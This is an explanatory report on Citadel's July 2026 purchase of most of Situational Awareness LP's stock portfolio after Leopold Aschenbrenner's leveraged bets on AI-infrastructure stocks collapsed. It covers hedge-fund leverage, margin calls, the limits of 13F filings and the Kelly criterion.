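# Citadel's purchase of the Situational Awareness stock portfolio, July 2026

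## What happened and who was involved

On 30 July 2026 Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund firm, bought most of the public stock portfolio of Situational Awareness LP, a hedge fund in San Francisco. A hedge fund is a private investment pool for institutions and wealthy people that is free to borrow and to bet on falling prices. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, had started Situational Awareness less than two years earlier and had borrowed heavily to bet on companies that supply chips, memory, data centres and power for AI. Those stocks fell sharply in July. The banks that had lent against them demanded cash, so the fund sold shares to raise it, then sold most of what was left to Citadel at a discount. The fund lost about 67% in July, according to a letter that Aschenbrenner sent to investors that day and that Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters. It stayed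 open and kept a portfolio of roughly $10bn, including a stake in the AI company Anthropic, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel acquires majority of Situational Awareness equity book after big losses* (2026).

Most of the deal terms come from unnamed people who spoke to CNBC, the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and Reuters, and the accounts don't always match. For instance, The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* reports that Citadel bought all of the fund's public stocks, while Reuters reports that it bought the majority. Citadel, the fund and three of the fund's main lenders declined to comment for a syndicated article that NDTV published as *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI*.

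### Leopold Aschenbrenner and his fund

Aschenbrenner, a German, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at 19, with a degree in economics and mathematics-statistics. He had no background in finance. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Sharon Goldman, 2025) describes how he got into it. At Columbia he co-founded a chapter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and effort. Its network led him to the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The charity collapsed in November 2022 along with Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, which had stolen its customers' money. There is no evidence that the charity's staff knew about the theft.

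In 2023 Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, saying he had leaked internal information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, and that people at OpenAI did this all the time. He attributes his firing to an earlier memo in which he called the company's protection against foreign theft of its secrets "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI replied that the security concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation".

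Two months later he published "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead", a 165-page essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. The abstract for a talk he gave that autumn, on Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and predicts that many trillions of dollars will go into processors, data centres and electricity before the end of the decade. If that much money was coming and share prices did not yet reflect it, shares in the companies about to receive it were cheap, and a hedge fund could profit by buying them. "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One investor asked him why he was not starting a venture capital fund, the usual way to back young technology companies. As the investor recalled it to Goldman,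 Aschenbrenner answered that AGI would change the whole economy so much that he could take full advantage only in the world's most liquid markets, where one can buy and sell quickly and in bulk.

The essay and the fund appeared so close together that some former colleagues suspected Aschenbrenner had begun planning while still at OpenAI. The blogger kiankyars (2026), who pieced together the fund's history from public filings, found a record that dates the legal entity to 6 May 2024, after Aschenbrenner was fired and before the essay was published. The registration date doesn't show when the planning began.

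On the Stanford page, he names his anchor investors as Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The Next Web reports that the trading firm Jane Street was also an early backer and that the starting capital was about $225m. The minimum investment was $5m.

In the summer of 2026 the fund still had only eight employees, four of whom worked on investments. The most senior after Aschenbrenner was Carl Shulman, the director of research, an AI forecaster who had once worked at the investor Peter Thiel's Clarium Capital. According to a regulatory filing from March 2026, Aschenbrenner owned between 50% and 75% of the management company and Shulman between 25% and 50%. A former OpenAI colleague of Aschenbrenner's told Goldman that they couldn't think of anybody who would trust someone so young with no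 record of managing money. But Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, invested some of his own money and became an adviser to the fund.

### Citadel

Citadel, the buyer, manages about $71bn. HedgeCo's *Citadel Opened a Short-Term Quant Equities Unit in Irvine* (2026) calls it the largest multi-strategy firm in the industry. A multi-strategy firm has many separate teams trading different things, from shares to commodities, so its results for the year don't depend on a single idea. Citadel's flagship fund is called Wellington.

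People often confuse Citadel, the hedge fund firm that bought Aschenbrenner's stocks, with Citadel Securities, which Griffin also founded. Citadel invests its clients' money and profits if those investments do well. Citadel Securities is a market maker established in 2002, according to Finextra's *Citadel Securities acquires automated trading desk assets from Citi*. It continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell shares, and earns money from the small gap between them.

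### How a hedge fund works

A hypothetical fund that raises $100 from investors starts with $100 of equity, which is what it owns minus what it owes. Fund managers usually collect two fees, a small percentage of the assets each year and a share of any profit. Situational Awareness charges both, according to *Situational Awareness LP*, a profile of the firm by the data vendor FINTRX. If the hypothetical fund charged 2% and 20% and its $100 grew to $150 in a year, the manager would receive about $12 and the investors would have about $138. In a year when the fund loses money, the manager earns no profit share but doesn't refund the losses.

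The fund spends its $100 on shares in a chip company at $10 each, then borrows another $100 to buy 10 more. It now has 20 shares worth $200 and equity of $100, so its leverage, the ratio of holdings to equity, is 2. Ignoring interest, if the share price rises to $11, the shares are worth $220, the debt is still $100, and equity is $120, so a 10% rise in the stock earns the investors 20%. If the price falls to $9, they lose 20%. The lender is a prime broker, a bank that lends to hedge funds, holds their securities as collateral and carries out their trades. In March 2026, Situational Awareness listed two prime brokers, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America.

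To make sure it gets its $100 back, the broker requires the fund's equity to stay at or above a minimum, say 40% of the value of the shares. At $8 a share, the holding is worth $160 and equity is $60, or 37.5%, so the broker makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral. The fund can meet it with $4 of new money. If it has no cash, it must sell $10 of shares to pay down the loan, two and a half times the $4 shortfall. Sen and Saini write that hedge funds typically borrow heavily and face margin calls when markets turn quickly against them.

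A hedge fund can also profit when a share price falls. Suppose the fund thinks a software company's shares, also priced at $10, are overpriced. It borrows five shares through its broker and sells them for $50. It now has a short position, which means it owes five shares. If the price drops to $8, the fund buys five shares for $40, returns them and keeps $10. If the price rises to $14, it has to spend $70 to buy them back and loses $20. The fund can gain at most $50, because a share price can't fall below zero, but its possible loss has no limit because the price can keep rising.

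Funds often hold shorts as partial insurance. If every stock drops 10%, the made-up fund loses $20 on its chip shares and makes $5 on its software short. The insurance works only while chip and software stocks move together. If chip stocks fall 10% while software stocks rise 10%, the fund loses $25.

Options let an investor make a bigger bet with less money up front. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price up to a certain date. Suppose the fund pays $1 each for calls on ten more chip shares, at a fixed price of $10. If the stock reaches $15, each call is worth $5, so the fund has turned $10 into $50. If the stock is at $10 or lower on the last day, the calls expire worthless, and a later rise in the price won't restore their value. A put option is the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value as the stock falls.

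The same ten calls show why a fund's public filings can mislead. Large investment managers in the United States must file a quarterly list of their US-traded stocks and options, called a 13F, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. The 13F counts an option at the value of the shares it covers. The fund paid $10 for its calls, but with the stock at $10, the filing would list them at $100.

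In a total return swap, a bank agrees to pay the fund any gain on, say, $50 of the chip stock, and the fund agrees to pay the bank any loss, plus a financing charge. The fund doesn't own the shares, but it might put up $10 as collateral. A 10% rise brings it $5 and a 10% fall costs it $5, much as if it had bought the stock with borrowed money. These swaps don't appear in a 13F. Neither do short positions, private stakes or many foreign shares. kiankyars calculated that Situational Awareness's 13F for the end of 2025 added up to only about 60% of the gross assets the firm reported to the SEC the following March.

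### Timeline

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner published the essay.
- September 2024: He founded the fund, by the date on Situational Awareness's own website.
- 1 November 2024: The fund took its first money from investors, according to a filing that kiankyars cites.
- 11 February 2025: The fund filed its first 13F, with six stocks worth $254.8m.
- 8 October 2025: Goldman reported that the fund managed more than $1.5bn.
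- 11 February 2026: The fund filed a 13F showing $5.5bn of stocks and options at the end of 2025.
- 18 May 2026: Its next 13F came to $13.68bn and showed $8.46bn of new put options, according to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026).
- 30 June 2026: The fund ended the first half of the year up about 439%.
- 24 July 2026: Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fund had "not been immune" to the fall in AI stocks, and invited them to add money on 1 August.
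- 29 July 2026: The Financial Times reported "heavy losses" at the fund late in the day, as Kim (2026) recounts.
- 29–30 July 2026: Citadel and the fund negotiated through the night, according to NDTV.
- 30 July 2026: They agreed the sale just before the US stock market opened.
- 30 July 2026: Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost about 67% in July and had removed all its leverage.
- August 2026: Citadel's flagship fund had gained 5.9% in July, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*.
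- 15 August 2026: Fortune (2026) reported that Jane Street had lost roughly $15bn in July.
- 24 August 2026: Citadel had sold 80% of the portfolio, according to Knab (2026), in *Citadel sold 80% of Situational Awareness portfolio gathering huge profits*.
- 24 August 2026: The SEC had sent subpoenas to large banks about the fund's trading, Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, reported.
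- October 2026: AI stocks fell again, after the fund had rebuilt a portfolio of them, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Aschenbrenner was exploring a relaunch with borrowed money and new capital, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).
- 24 November 2026: The trade publication Risk.net, in *Hedge fund of the year* (2026), gave Citadel its award and cited the profit on the portfolio.
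- 26 November 2026: The fund had lost 65% in the third quarter and was up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

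## What the fund owned and why

The investment case started from the claim in Aschenbrenner's essay that AI on the scale he forecast would need trillion-dollar computer clusters that draw gigawatts of electricity around the clock. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. He argued that the builders would run short of electricity, transformers, transmission lines, cooling and land before chips, according to the summary in *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*.

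AI progress can raise suppliers' share prices by creating shortages. AI companies get better models by using more computing, and better models bring in customers, whose money pays for still more computing. Suppliers can't keep up, because a power plant, a grid connection or a memory-chip factory takes years to build, so whatever is scarce gets more expensive. Suppliers' costs hardly change, so their profits rise much faster than their prices. For example, a memory maker that sells a chip for $100 and spends $80 making it earns $20. If a shortage raises the price by 50%, to $150, the profit rises by 250%, to $70.

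The last step depends on what other investors expect. If they already expect the $150 price, they will have bid up the shares, and even a perfect forecast of AI earns nothing extra. When Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter in November 2026, he still thought the market expected too little. Huxiu's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), a Chinese account of the letter, reports that he predicted the leading AI labs would together be earning revenue at a rate of more than $1tn a year by the end of 2027, while professional investors expected $120bn to $200bn.

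### The holdings

kiankyars describes the fund's listed stocks as a bet on AI's bottlenecks, and the filings show Aschenbrenner moving from one bottleneck to the next. He began with electricity. Three of the six stocks in the first filing, for the end of 2024, were power producers: Vistra, Talen and Constellation. Two others, Vertiv and Modine, make cooling equipment. A year later he had sold all five and his largest shareholding was Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells generate electricity on the spot, so that a data centre needn't wait for a grid connection. Bloom's chief executive called such systems "a vital business necessity" for data centres, as the website Residual Research notes, and the fund had $911m of Bloom stock and options at the end of 2025. In the next three months it sold more than a third of its Bloom shares. The ones it kept were worth $879m, slightly more than the whole shareholding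 had been worth before the sale, because the price had risen by more than half.

The fund also invested in computing capacity through CoreWeave, which buys AI chips, installs them in data centres and rents them out. At the end of 2025, the fund's CoreWeave shares and call options made up 22% of its 13F total. In January 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia invested $2bn in CoreWeave. Huxiu lists Fluidstack, another supplier of computing capacity, among the fund's bets.

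The fund owned Core Scientific, IREN, Riot Platforms, CleanSpark, Bitfarms and several other bitcoin miners for the same reason. A miner runs warehouses full of computers that compete to earn new bitcoin, so it already has buildings and a large supply of electricity, which an AI company would otherwise wait years for. If the miner replaces its machines with AI chips, or rents the site to a company that will, the electricity may be worth far more than the bitcoin it used to produce.

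The fund's dealings in Core Scientific are unusually well documented, because an investor with more than 5% of a US-listed company has to disclose the stake. In August 2025 the fund reported owning 5.8%, which had cost $213m. The next day it sold 1.6 million shares, but it started buying again in September and held 9.4% by 14 October. The quarterly filings alone show only a stake that grew steadily.

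The fund was late to buy memory stocks, but they became its biggest bet. AI processors sit idle unless memory chips feed them data fast enough, and that data also has to be stored. SanDisk makes the flash chips used for storage. At the end of September 2025 the fund had 115,000 SanDisk shares, worth $12.9m. By the end of March 2026 it had 1.14 million, worth $724m. The share price rose from about $112 in September to $2,274 on 30 June, so the March holding would have grown to $2.6bn without another purchase. But Leslie Picker of CNBC reported that Aschenbrenner had "dramatically increased stakes" in SanDisk and Micron, another memory maker, during the second quarter, and that the two came to more than $11bn of long exposure (bets on a rise) on 30 June. *Situational Awareness' 13F Reveals an $11 Billion AI Bet That Unraveled* (Richmond, 2026) quotes her and gives the companies' results, which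 look much like the shortage in the investment case. Micron's gross margin reached 84.9%, meaning that only about $15 of every $100 in sales went on producing the chips. SanDisk had signed ten contracts committing customers to at least $93.9bn of revenue.

SK Hynix, a South Korean company, makes the fast memory that sits beside AI processors. Huxiu names it among the fund's main holdings, along with the Japanese flash maker Kioxia. Most US investors found SK Hynix awkward to own. They could trade in Seoul, outside American hours, or buy unsponsored American depositary receipts (ADRs), according to The Business Times' *SK Hynix seeks access to AI investors in US$29 billion Nasdaq listing* (2026). ADRs are certificates that stand for foreign shares and trade in the United States, and banks issue unsponsored ones without the company's involvement. SK Hynix decided to list its own ADRs on the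 Nasdaq exchange on 10 July and filed to raise up to $29bn, enough to beat the record Alibaba set in 2014, according to *SK Hynix sets a $29 billion US listing* (Stan, 2026). A record sell-off in Seoul followed the $26.5bn debut, according to *SK Hynix shines on Wall Street* (Cheng, 2026).

A US listing could bring new buyers to SK Hynix stock and make an existing holder's position easier to trade. It also affects what outsiders can see, because funds generally report Nasdaq-listed ADRs in their 13F filings but not Seoul-listed shares. Any SK Hynix shares the fund held in Seoul before July therefore did not appear in those filings.

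Anthropic was the fund's largest investment in a private company, according to Huxiu. It buys the computing that the suppliers sell, so owning part of the company protects the fund if the labs, rather than the suppliers, keep most of the profit from AI. The investment offers much less protection if AI earns less than Aschenbrenner expects, because Anthropic would then be worth less and have less to spend on suppliers. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) says that Aschenbrenner's wife, Avital Balwit, is chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

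The fund was quick to sell when it thought a stock's price had caught up with its value. Lumentum, which makes optical parts for moving data between machines, was 8.7% of the 13F total at the end of 2025, and the fund had sold all of it by March. The fund held call options on a constant 20.2 million shares of the chipmaker Intel throughout 2025, then exited the whole position in early 2026.

### The bets on falling prices

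Aschenbrenner also expected AI to ruin some companies. A firm that sells software, or the labour of people who write it, is in trouble if its customers can get AI to do the same work for less. Varun quotes the journalist Stephen Witt, who writes in the New Yorker that financiers use the term "Leopold trade" for buying data-centre suppliers and betting against vulnerable software stocks. According to Huxiu, Aschenbrenner wrote in the November letter that more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, might turn out to have limited value.

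Almost none of the fund's bets against software companies were public, because 13F filings don't include short positions. The only one disclosed was a put option on Infosys, an Indian company that writes and maintains software for other businesses. The option covered $8.9m of stock at the end of 2025.

The puts on chipmakers, by contrast, were public. The filing for 31 March 2026 listed positions totalling $13.68bn, of which $8.46bn were puts. The largest put position, at $2.04bn, was on an exchange-traded fund of chip stocks. The next largest was on Nvidia, at $1.57bn, followed by Oracle, Broadcom and AMD at around $1bn each. There were smaller puts on Micron, TSMC (the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced chips), ASML and Intel. Oracle isn't a chipmaker, but it was spending heavily on data centres.

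Aschenbrenner believed in the AI boom, yet the fund bought many puts on the companies at the centre of it. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* explains them as insurance. On this reading, he thought that everybody already knew about Nvidia and Broadcom, that their prices left no room for disappointment, and that the power and hosting companies were still cheap. Others took the puts as a prediction that the stocks would fall. "He may have just called the top," the analyst Josh Kale wrote on X on the day the filing came out. The fund held both calls and puts on Micron and TSMC, which suggests that it expected big moves in those two stocks but didn't want to bet on a direction. Aschenbrenner does seem to have doubts about Nvidia. In November he told investors that he expected it to lose its moat, the advantage that keeps competitors away (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor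 letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*).

The $8.46bn is a notional value, which is the value of the shares the puts covered, not what the fund paid for the puts. The Nvidia puts covered 8,992,300 shares at about $174 each, or $1.57bn. If the fund had paid, say, $10 a share for these puts, it would have spent $90m and could have lost no more than that. The filing doesn't give the price the fund paid, the price at which the puts let it sell the shares, or the date they expired. Without those details, nobody outside the fund could work out how much protection the puts gave.

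The headline total is also misleading because it adds bets on a rise to bets on a fall. A fund with $1bn of chip stocks and puts on the same $1bn of stocks has a 13F total of $2bn, but it is taking less risk than if it held only the stocks.

This makes the growth of early 2026 mostly an illusion. The total rose by $8.16bn in three months, and new puts account for more than all of that. Stocks and calls together fell from $5.5bn to $5.2bn, as the data site BitcoinMiningStock points out. *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* attributes about a third of the growth to new money from investors and the rest to rising prices, which can't be right if the stocks and calls shrank. BitcoinMiningStock wrongly describes the new puts as the fund's first meaningful ones. The filing for June 2025 had a $570m put on the same chip-stock fund, and by that September Aschenbrenner also held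 puts on Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC and Micron. He had dropped all of them by the end of the year.

### The 13F record

The table separates the puts from everything else. The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from kiankyars's tables, those for March 2026 from *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*, and the last total from Huxiu.

| Holdings on | 13F total | Puts (notional) | Stocks and calls |
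|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | $0.25bn | none | $0.25bn |
| 31 March 2025 | $1.01bn | none | $1.01bn |
| 30 June 2025 | $2.12bn | $0.57bn | $1.55bn |
| 30 September 2025 | $4.14bn | $0.89bn | $3.25bn |
| 31 December 2025 | $5.52bn | $0.01bn | $5.51bn |
| 31 March 2026 | $13.68bn | $8.46bn | $5.22bn |
| 30 June 2026 | about $20bn | – | – |
| 30 September 2026 | $1.58bn | – | – |

The June 2026 total is estimated from the September figure and the 92% drop between the two filings (Beren, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter*). If the estimate is about right, Micron and SanDisk made up more than half of the fund's disclosed holdings on 30 June.

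Even the column for stocks and calls is a poor measure of the fund's performance, because investors kept adding money. The fund's main US vehicle had raised $998m by September 2025 and $1.76bn by March 2026.

The September 2026 filing led at least one reader to mistake sales for losses. Klotter (2026), in *13F-Filing*, told readers of a German investment magazine that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026. The fund had actually sold most of its listed stocks to Citadel and was still up 88.5% for the year. A 13F leaves out the shares a fund has sold, whether at a profit or a loss, and the cash it received for them.

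A 13F leaves out short positions, most swaps, private stakes, shares listed only abroad, bonds, cash, options the fund has sold, and money it has borrowed.

Three funds could file identical reports showing $1bn of Micron stock and still carry very different risks. The first might have paid for it entirely with its investors' money. The second might have borrowed $750m of the price, so a 25% fall would wipe out its equity. The third might also have a $1bn short position in Micron, so it would neither gain nor lose when the price moves.

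A large part of Situational Awareness's portfolio did not appear in its 13F filings. The 13F for the end of 2025 covered 60% of gross assets, according to kiankyars, but that included $1.6bn of options at notional value. The shares alone were worth $3.9bn, or 42% of gross assets. At its peak in the summer the fund had $45bn of assets, according to Richmond, and a 13F total of about $20bn would be less than half of that. Neither comparison includes the short positions, which outsiders could not measure.

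The information was also old. Managers have 45 days after the end of a quarter to file (Seward & Kissel, *2026 SKRC Compliance Calendar Weeklies Feb 3*, 2026), and the fund's 30 June holdings became public in mid-August, more than two weeks after the sale to Citadel. In July, the newest public filing showed its holdings on 31 March, when it had $8.46bn of chip puts and had not yet built its huge position in memory. An outsider relying on that filing would have thought a fall in chip stocks might even make the fund money.

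### Whether the two sides offset each other

The software shorts and the infrastructure stocks were largely the same bet. If AI spending grew faster than the market expected, the suppliers' shares would rise and software companies would look more threatened, so the fund would gain on both positions. If investors began to doubt AI, the suppliers' shares would fall and software stocks might well recover as the threat to them receded, in which case the fund would lose on both. The shorts mainly protected the fund against events that would pull down both groups of stocks, such as a recession or a jump in interest rates.

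The chip puts did hedge against disappointing AI spending. If it fell short, Nvidia and Broadcom would probably fall along with the power companies and the miners, and the puts would pay out. If the boom continued, the fund would lose only what it had paid for the puts.

But the fund's puts on chip stocks gave less protection as prices rose, and chip stocks rose sharply after 31 March. If a put gives the right to sell a share at $100 and the stock climbs from $100 to $150, the stock has to fall by more than a third before the put is worth using on its last day. To stay protected, a fund has to keep buying new puts with higher strike prices. Aschenbrenner was also moving the fund into memory chipmakers. By June its largest listed holdings, Micron and SanDisk, were in the industry it had insured against in March.

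Picker counted Micron among the fund's biggest long positions on 30 June, but Huxiu, summarising Aschenbrenner's letter, reports that the fund was short Micron and software stocks in July and that these shorts did not make up for the fall in its long positions. Both accounts could be true, since the fund could have sold its Micron stock and gone short after 30 June, or owned call options while shorting the shares. Shorting Micron would have been a sensible partial hedge for long positions in SanDisk and SK Hynix, because memory stocks tend to move together. The combined position would still have lost money if SanDisk and SK Hynix fell further than Micron.

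## How borrowing multiplied the gains and the losses

When a fund's long and short positions lose money together, its investors' losses depend on how much it has borrowed. With leverage L, a fall of x in the assets reduces the equity by L times x, and a fall of 1/L wipes it out. For example, a fund with $100 of equity and $400 of stocks has leverage of 4, so a 25% fall in the stocks wipes out its equity.

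The lender steps in well before then. Suppose it requires equity of at least a share m of the assets. For each $1 of equity, the fund starts with L dollars of assets and L − 1 dollars of debt. After a fall of x, the assets are worth L(1 − x), and the debt may be at most a share 1 − m of that. The margin call therefore comes at

x = 1 − (L − 1) / (L(1 − m))

Nobody has reported how much equity Situational Awareness's banks required, so this example assumes 15% of the portfolio's value. At leverage of 4, the banks make a margin call after the stocks fall about 12%, from $400 to $353. The debt is still $300, so the investors have already lost 47% of their money.

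| Leverage | Borrowed per $1 of equity | Fall that triggers a margin call (m = 15%) | Fall that wipes out the equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1 | 41% | 50% |
| 3 | $2 | 22% | 33% |
| 4 | $3 | 12% | 25% |
| 5 | $4 | 6% | 20% |

Once stocks fall past the threshold, a small further drop forces a large sale. If the $400 of stocks falls 15%, to $340, a fund with no spare cash has to sell $73 of stock to meet the 15% requirement. That is more than a fifth of what it owns, and sales that large can push prices down further. The lender can also raise m. If m goes above 25%, a fund with leverage of 4 gets a margin call even if prices haven't changed.

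### What "three to four times" means

Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites the Wall Street Journal for the claim that Aschenbrenner was "leveraged three to four times", but explains this as borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. Leverage is the ratio of assets to capital, so borrowing that much would mean leverage of 4 to 5, not 3 to 4. Across both readings, under the 15% assumption, the first margin call could have come after a fall of anywhere from 6% to 22%.

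In *Trading 000*, the blogger samirvarma, who has managed money for thirty years, takes the Journal to mean borrowing, and adds that it said "or sometimes more" and that the fund also had options. *A Story as Old as Time*, by the economist Craig Pirrong (cpirrong, 2026), gives leverage of "reputedly 4x". According to NDTV, some banks offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital, which would allow leverage of 5 to 6, but these offers don't establish how much the fund borrowed. *Trading 000* also reports that The New York Times saw a document for investors in which the fund said it would set no limit on its leverage.

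Leverage also changes whenever prices do. A fund that has $200 of stocks and $100 of debt has leverage of 2. If the stocks fall by a third, they are worth $133, equity is $33, and leverage is 4, even though the fund hasn't borrowed more. Its investors have lost 67%, the same percentage that Aschenbrenner's investors lost in July. So a fund reported to have leverage of 4 at the end of that month could have started it with much less.

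Rising prices reduce leverage. After a 25% rise, the fund that had $400 of stocks and $300 of debt has $500 of stocks and $200 of equity, so its leverage falls from 4 to 2.5. A manager who wants to keep it at 4 has to borrow another $300 and buy more stock at the higher price. If prices then fall 20%, back to where they began, the fund has $640 of stocks and $600 of debt. Its investors have $40 left of their original $100. They would still have the full $100 if the manager had not borrowed more.

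samirvarma credits the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine with pointing out this trap. It isn't clear how far Aschenbrenner fell into it, but NDTV reports that he was looking for more banks to finance his bets while some of his positions were at record highs.

### Checking the returns

The reported returns are consistent with one another. A 439% gain in the first half of 2026 turned $100 into $539. A 67% loss in July left about $178, close to the 80% gain for the year that Aschenbrenner gave in his letter of 30 July. The fund would then have had to triple to get back to its June high. A 65% loss over the third quarter leaves $189, which matches the 88.5% gain for the year through September that Hedgeweek reports. By this arithmetic, the fund gained about 6% in August and September, after it had removed its leverage.

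The 67% loss in the letter must be a loss on the whole fund, including its private stakes, because otherwise it is inconsistent with the 439% gain and the 80% gain for the year. Calcalist misreads it as a loss on the fund's public stock portfolio of roughly $16bn.

Borrowing probably contributed a lot to the first-half gain, but the size of the gain alone doesn't prove that. SanDisk's share price rose almost tenfold between the end of 2025 and 30 June, so a fund with half its money in SanDisk could have made more than 400% without borrowing. But SanDisk was less than 5% of the fund's 13F total at the start of the year.

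### How big the fund was

Reports disagree on the fund's size. samirvarma, who compared the coverage, found that the Journal and Business Insider put its peak at roughly $45bn, while the New York Times put it at around $30bn. The Financial Times reported that about $10bn was left at the end of July, and the New York Times reported about $8bn. Earlier in the summer, the figure usually reported was just over $20bn.

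Part of the gap comes from the difference in dates. *When AI Hype Outran the Money*, by weijinresearch, says that the fund managed over $20bn by June and had gained roughly 270% in the first five months of the year. To reach a gain of 439% by the end of June, it must have gained about 46% that month, which would have turned $20bn into $29bn without any new money from investors.

The rest of the gap is probably debt, which adds to a fund's assets but not to its equity. Roytburg describes the $45bn as capital, while The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* attributes the figure to CNBC and describes it as assets. The July loss helps show which is right, because a fund's return is measured on its equity.

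| Equity on 30 June | Loss of 67% | Equity left |
|---|---|---|
| $45bn | $30bn | $15bn |
| $30bn | $20bn | $10bn |
| $24bn | $16bn | $8bn |

If the fund had $45bn of equity, it should have had about $15bn left, but no report puts the remainder above about $10bn. Equity of $30bn fits the reported figures. The Free Press puts the loss at roughly $35bn, which would be 78% of $45bn. That figure appears to be $45bn minus the remaining $10bn, and if the $45bn was total assets, the subtraction counts repaid loans as losses. For example, if the fund had $30bn of equity and $15bn of debt, it held $45bn of assets. After losing $20bn on its investments and repaying the $15bn, it would have $10bn left.

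The regulatory filings also make $45bn of equity look unlikely. With no new money, the fund would have needed $8.3bn of equity at the start of the year to reach $45bn by the end of June. In March it reported gross assets, which include anything bought with borrowed money, of $9.28bn, as kiankyars found. If $8.3bn of that was equity, only about $1bn was debt, which is little for a fund known for borrowing. To reach $30bn, the fund would have needed $5.6bn of equity at the start of the year. Money from new investors would lower both starting amounts, but the fund's main US vehicle had raised only $1.76bn in total by then.

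However, $45bn of assets on $30bn of equity is leverage of only 1.5, half the lowest reading of the Journal's figure. At leverage of 4, $30bn of equity would have meant $120bn of assets, about six times the fund's estimated 13F total for June. The falls in share prices also suggest lower leverage. samirvarma calculated that SanDisk fell 55% between 30 June and 29 July, Nebius and Bloom Energy 46%, CoreWeave 39%, and Micron and IREN 36%. The simple average is 43%. A fund that held an equal amount of each at leverage of 4 would have lost all its equity before the end of July, compared with 65% of it at leverage of 1.5.

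Losses on the fund's shorts would make the implied leverage even lower. Adobe, which the fund reportedly shorted, rose 28% over the same period, and four other large software companies rose between 17% and 37%. A fund with $120 of those falling stocks and $60 of software shorts for every $100 of equity would have lost about 67%.

These estimates leave out a lot, and leverage is the least certain of the numbers reported about the fund. The fund may have started July with more debt and sold stock early in the decline. It held options, whose value can move much faster than the share price. The Journal's figure may cover only the listed stocks, since banks won't lend against private shares that are hard to sell. The fund's private stake in Anthropic alone was worth about $5bn. Or the figure may date from late July, when losses had pushed the leverage ratio up.

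### Early and late investors

NDTV points out that investors' results depended heavily on when they joined. The table shows how $100 would have grown or shrunk from four starting dates, using the returns above and samirvarma's figure of roughly 200% for 2025.

| Joined on | Value on 30 June 2026 | Value on 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | about $1,620 | about $530 |
| 1 January 2026 | $539 | $178 |
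| 1 June 2026 | $146 | $48 |
| 1 July 2026 | $100 | $33 |

In *I wish I sold the top*, the newsletter writer Jeff puts the fund's return from its start to the end of June at over 1,500%, which agrees with the top row.

An early investor could lose far more dollars than a late one and still make a large profit. Someone who put in $5m at the start of 2025 had about $81m on 30 June and lost $54m in July. That left $27m, more than five times the original investment. Someone who put in $25m on 1 July lost less than $17m, but all of it came out of their original investment. samirvarma reports that the fund locked some investors in for several years, so the early investor may never have been able to withdraw the $81m.

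This is also why a fund can be up for the year while its investors, taken together, have lost money. Suppose one person invests $100 on 1 January and has $539 by the end of June. On 1 July a second person invests $539. After a 67% loss, the two have $356 left from a combined investment of $639. Together they have lost 44%, while the fund correctly reports a gain of 78% for the year. The amount invested in Situational Awareness in the weeks before the crash isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether its investors as a whole made or lost money on the year.

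### The Kelly criterion

A fund can be right about a stock and still borrow too much to buy it. In 1956 John Kelly, a scientist at Bell Labs, worked out the bet size that makes money grow fastest over the long run for someone with an edge.

A gain and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel. If $100 rises 10% and then falls 10%, $99 is left. With leverage of 2, the moves are 20% and $96 is left. With leverage of 4, they are 40% and $84 is left. Doubling the leverage doubles the average gain but roughly quadruples this loss, so past a certain point, borrowing more makes the money grow more slowly.

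The formula needs two numbers. One is the mean excess return, the average amount by which the investment beats cash in a year. The other is the variance, which is the square of the volatility, a measure of how widely returns swing from year to year. If the fund keeps its leverage constant and borrows at the interest rate on cash, its long-run growth rate is

cash rate + L × (mean excess return) − L² × (variance) / 2

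This is highest when leverage equals

f = (mean excess return) / (variance)

At twice that level, the second and third terms cancel out. The investor puts up with enormous swings but in the long run earns only what cash would have paid. Above that, the investor does worse than cash even though the investment beats cash on average.

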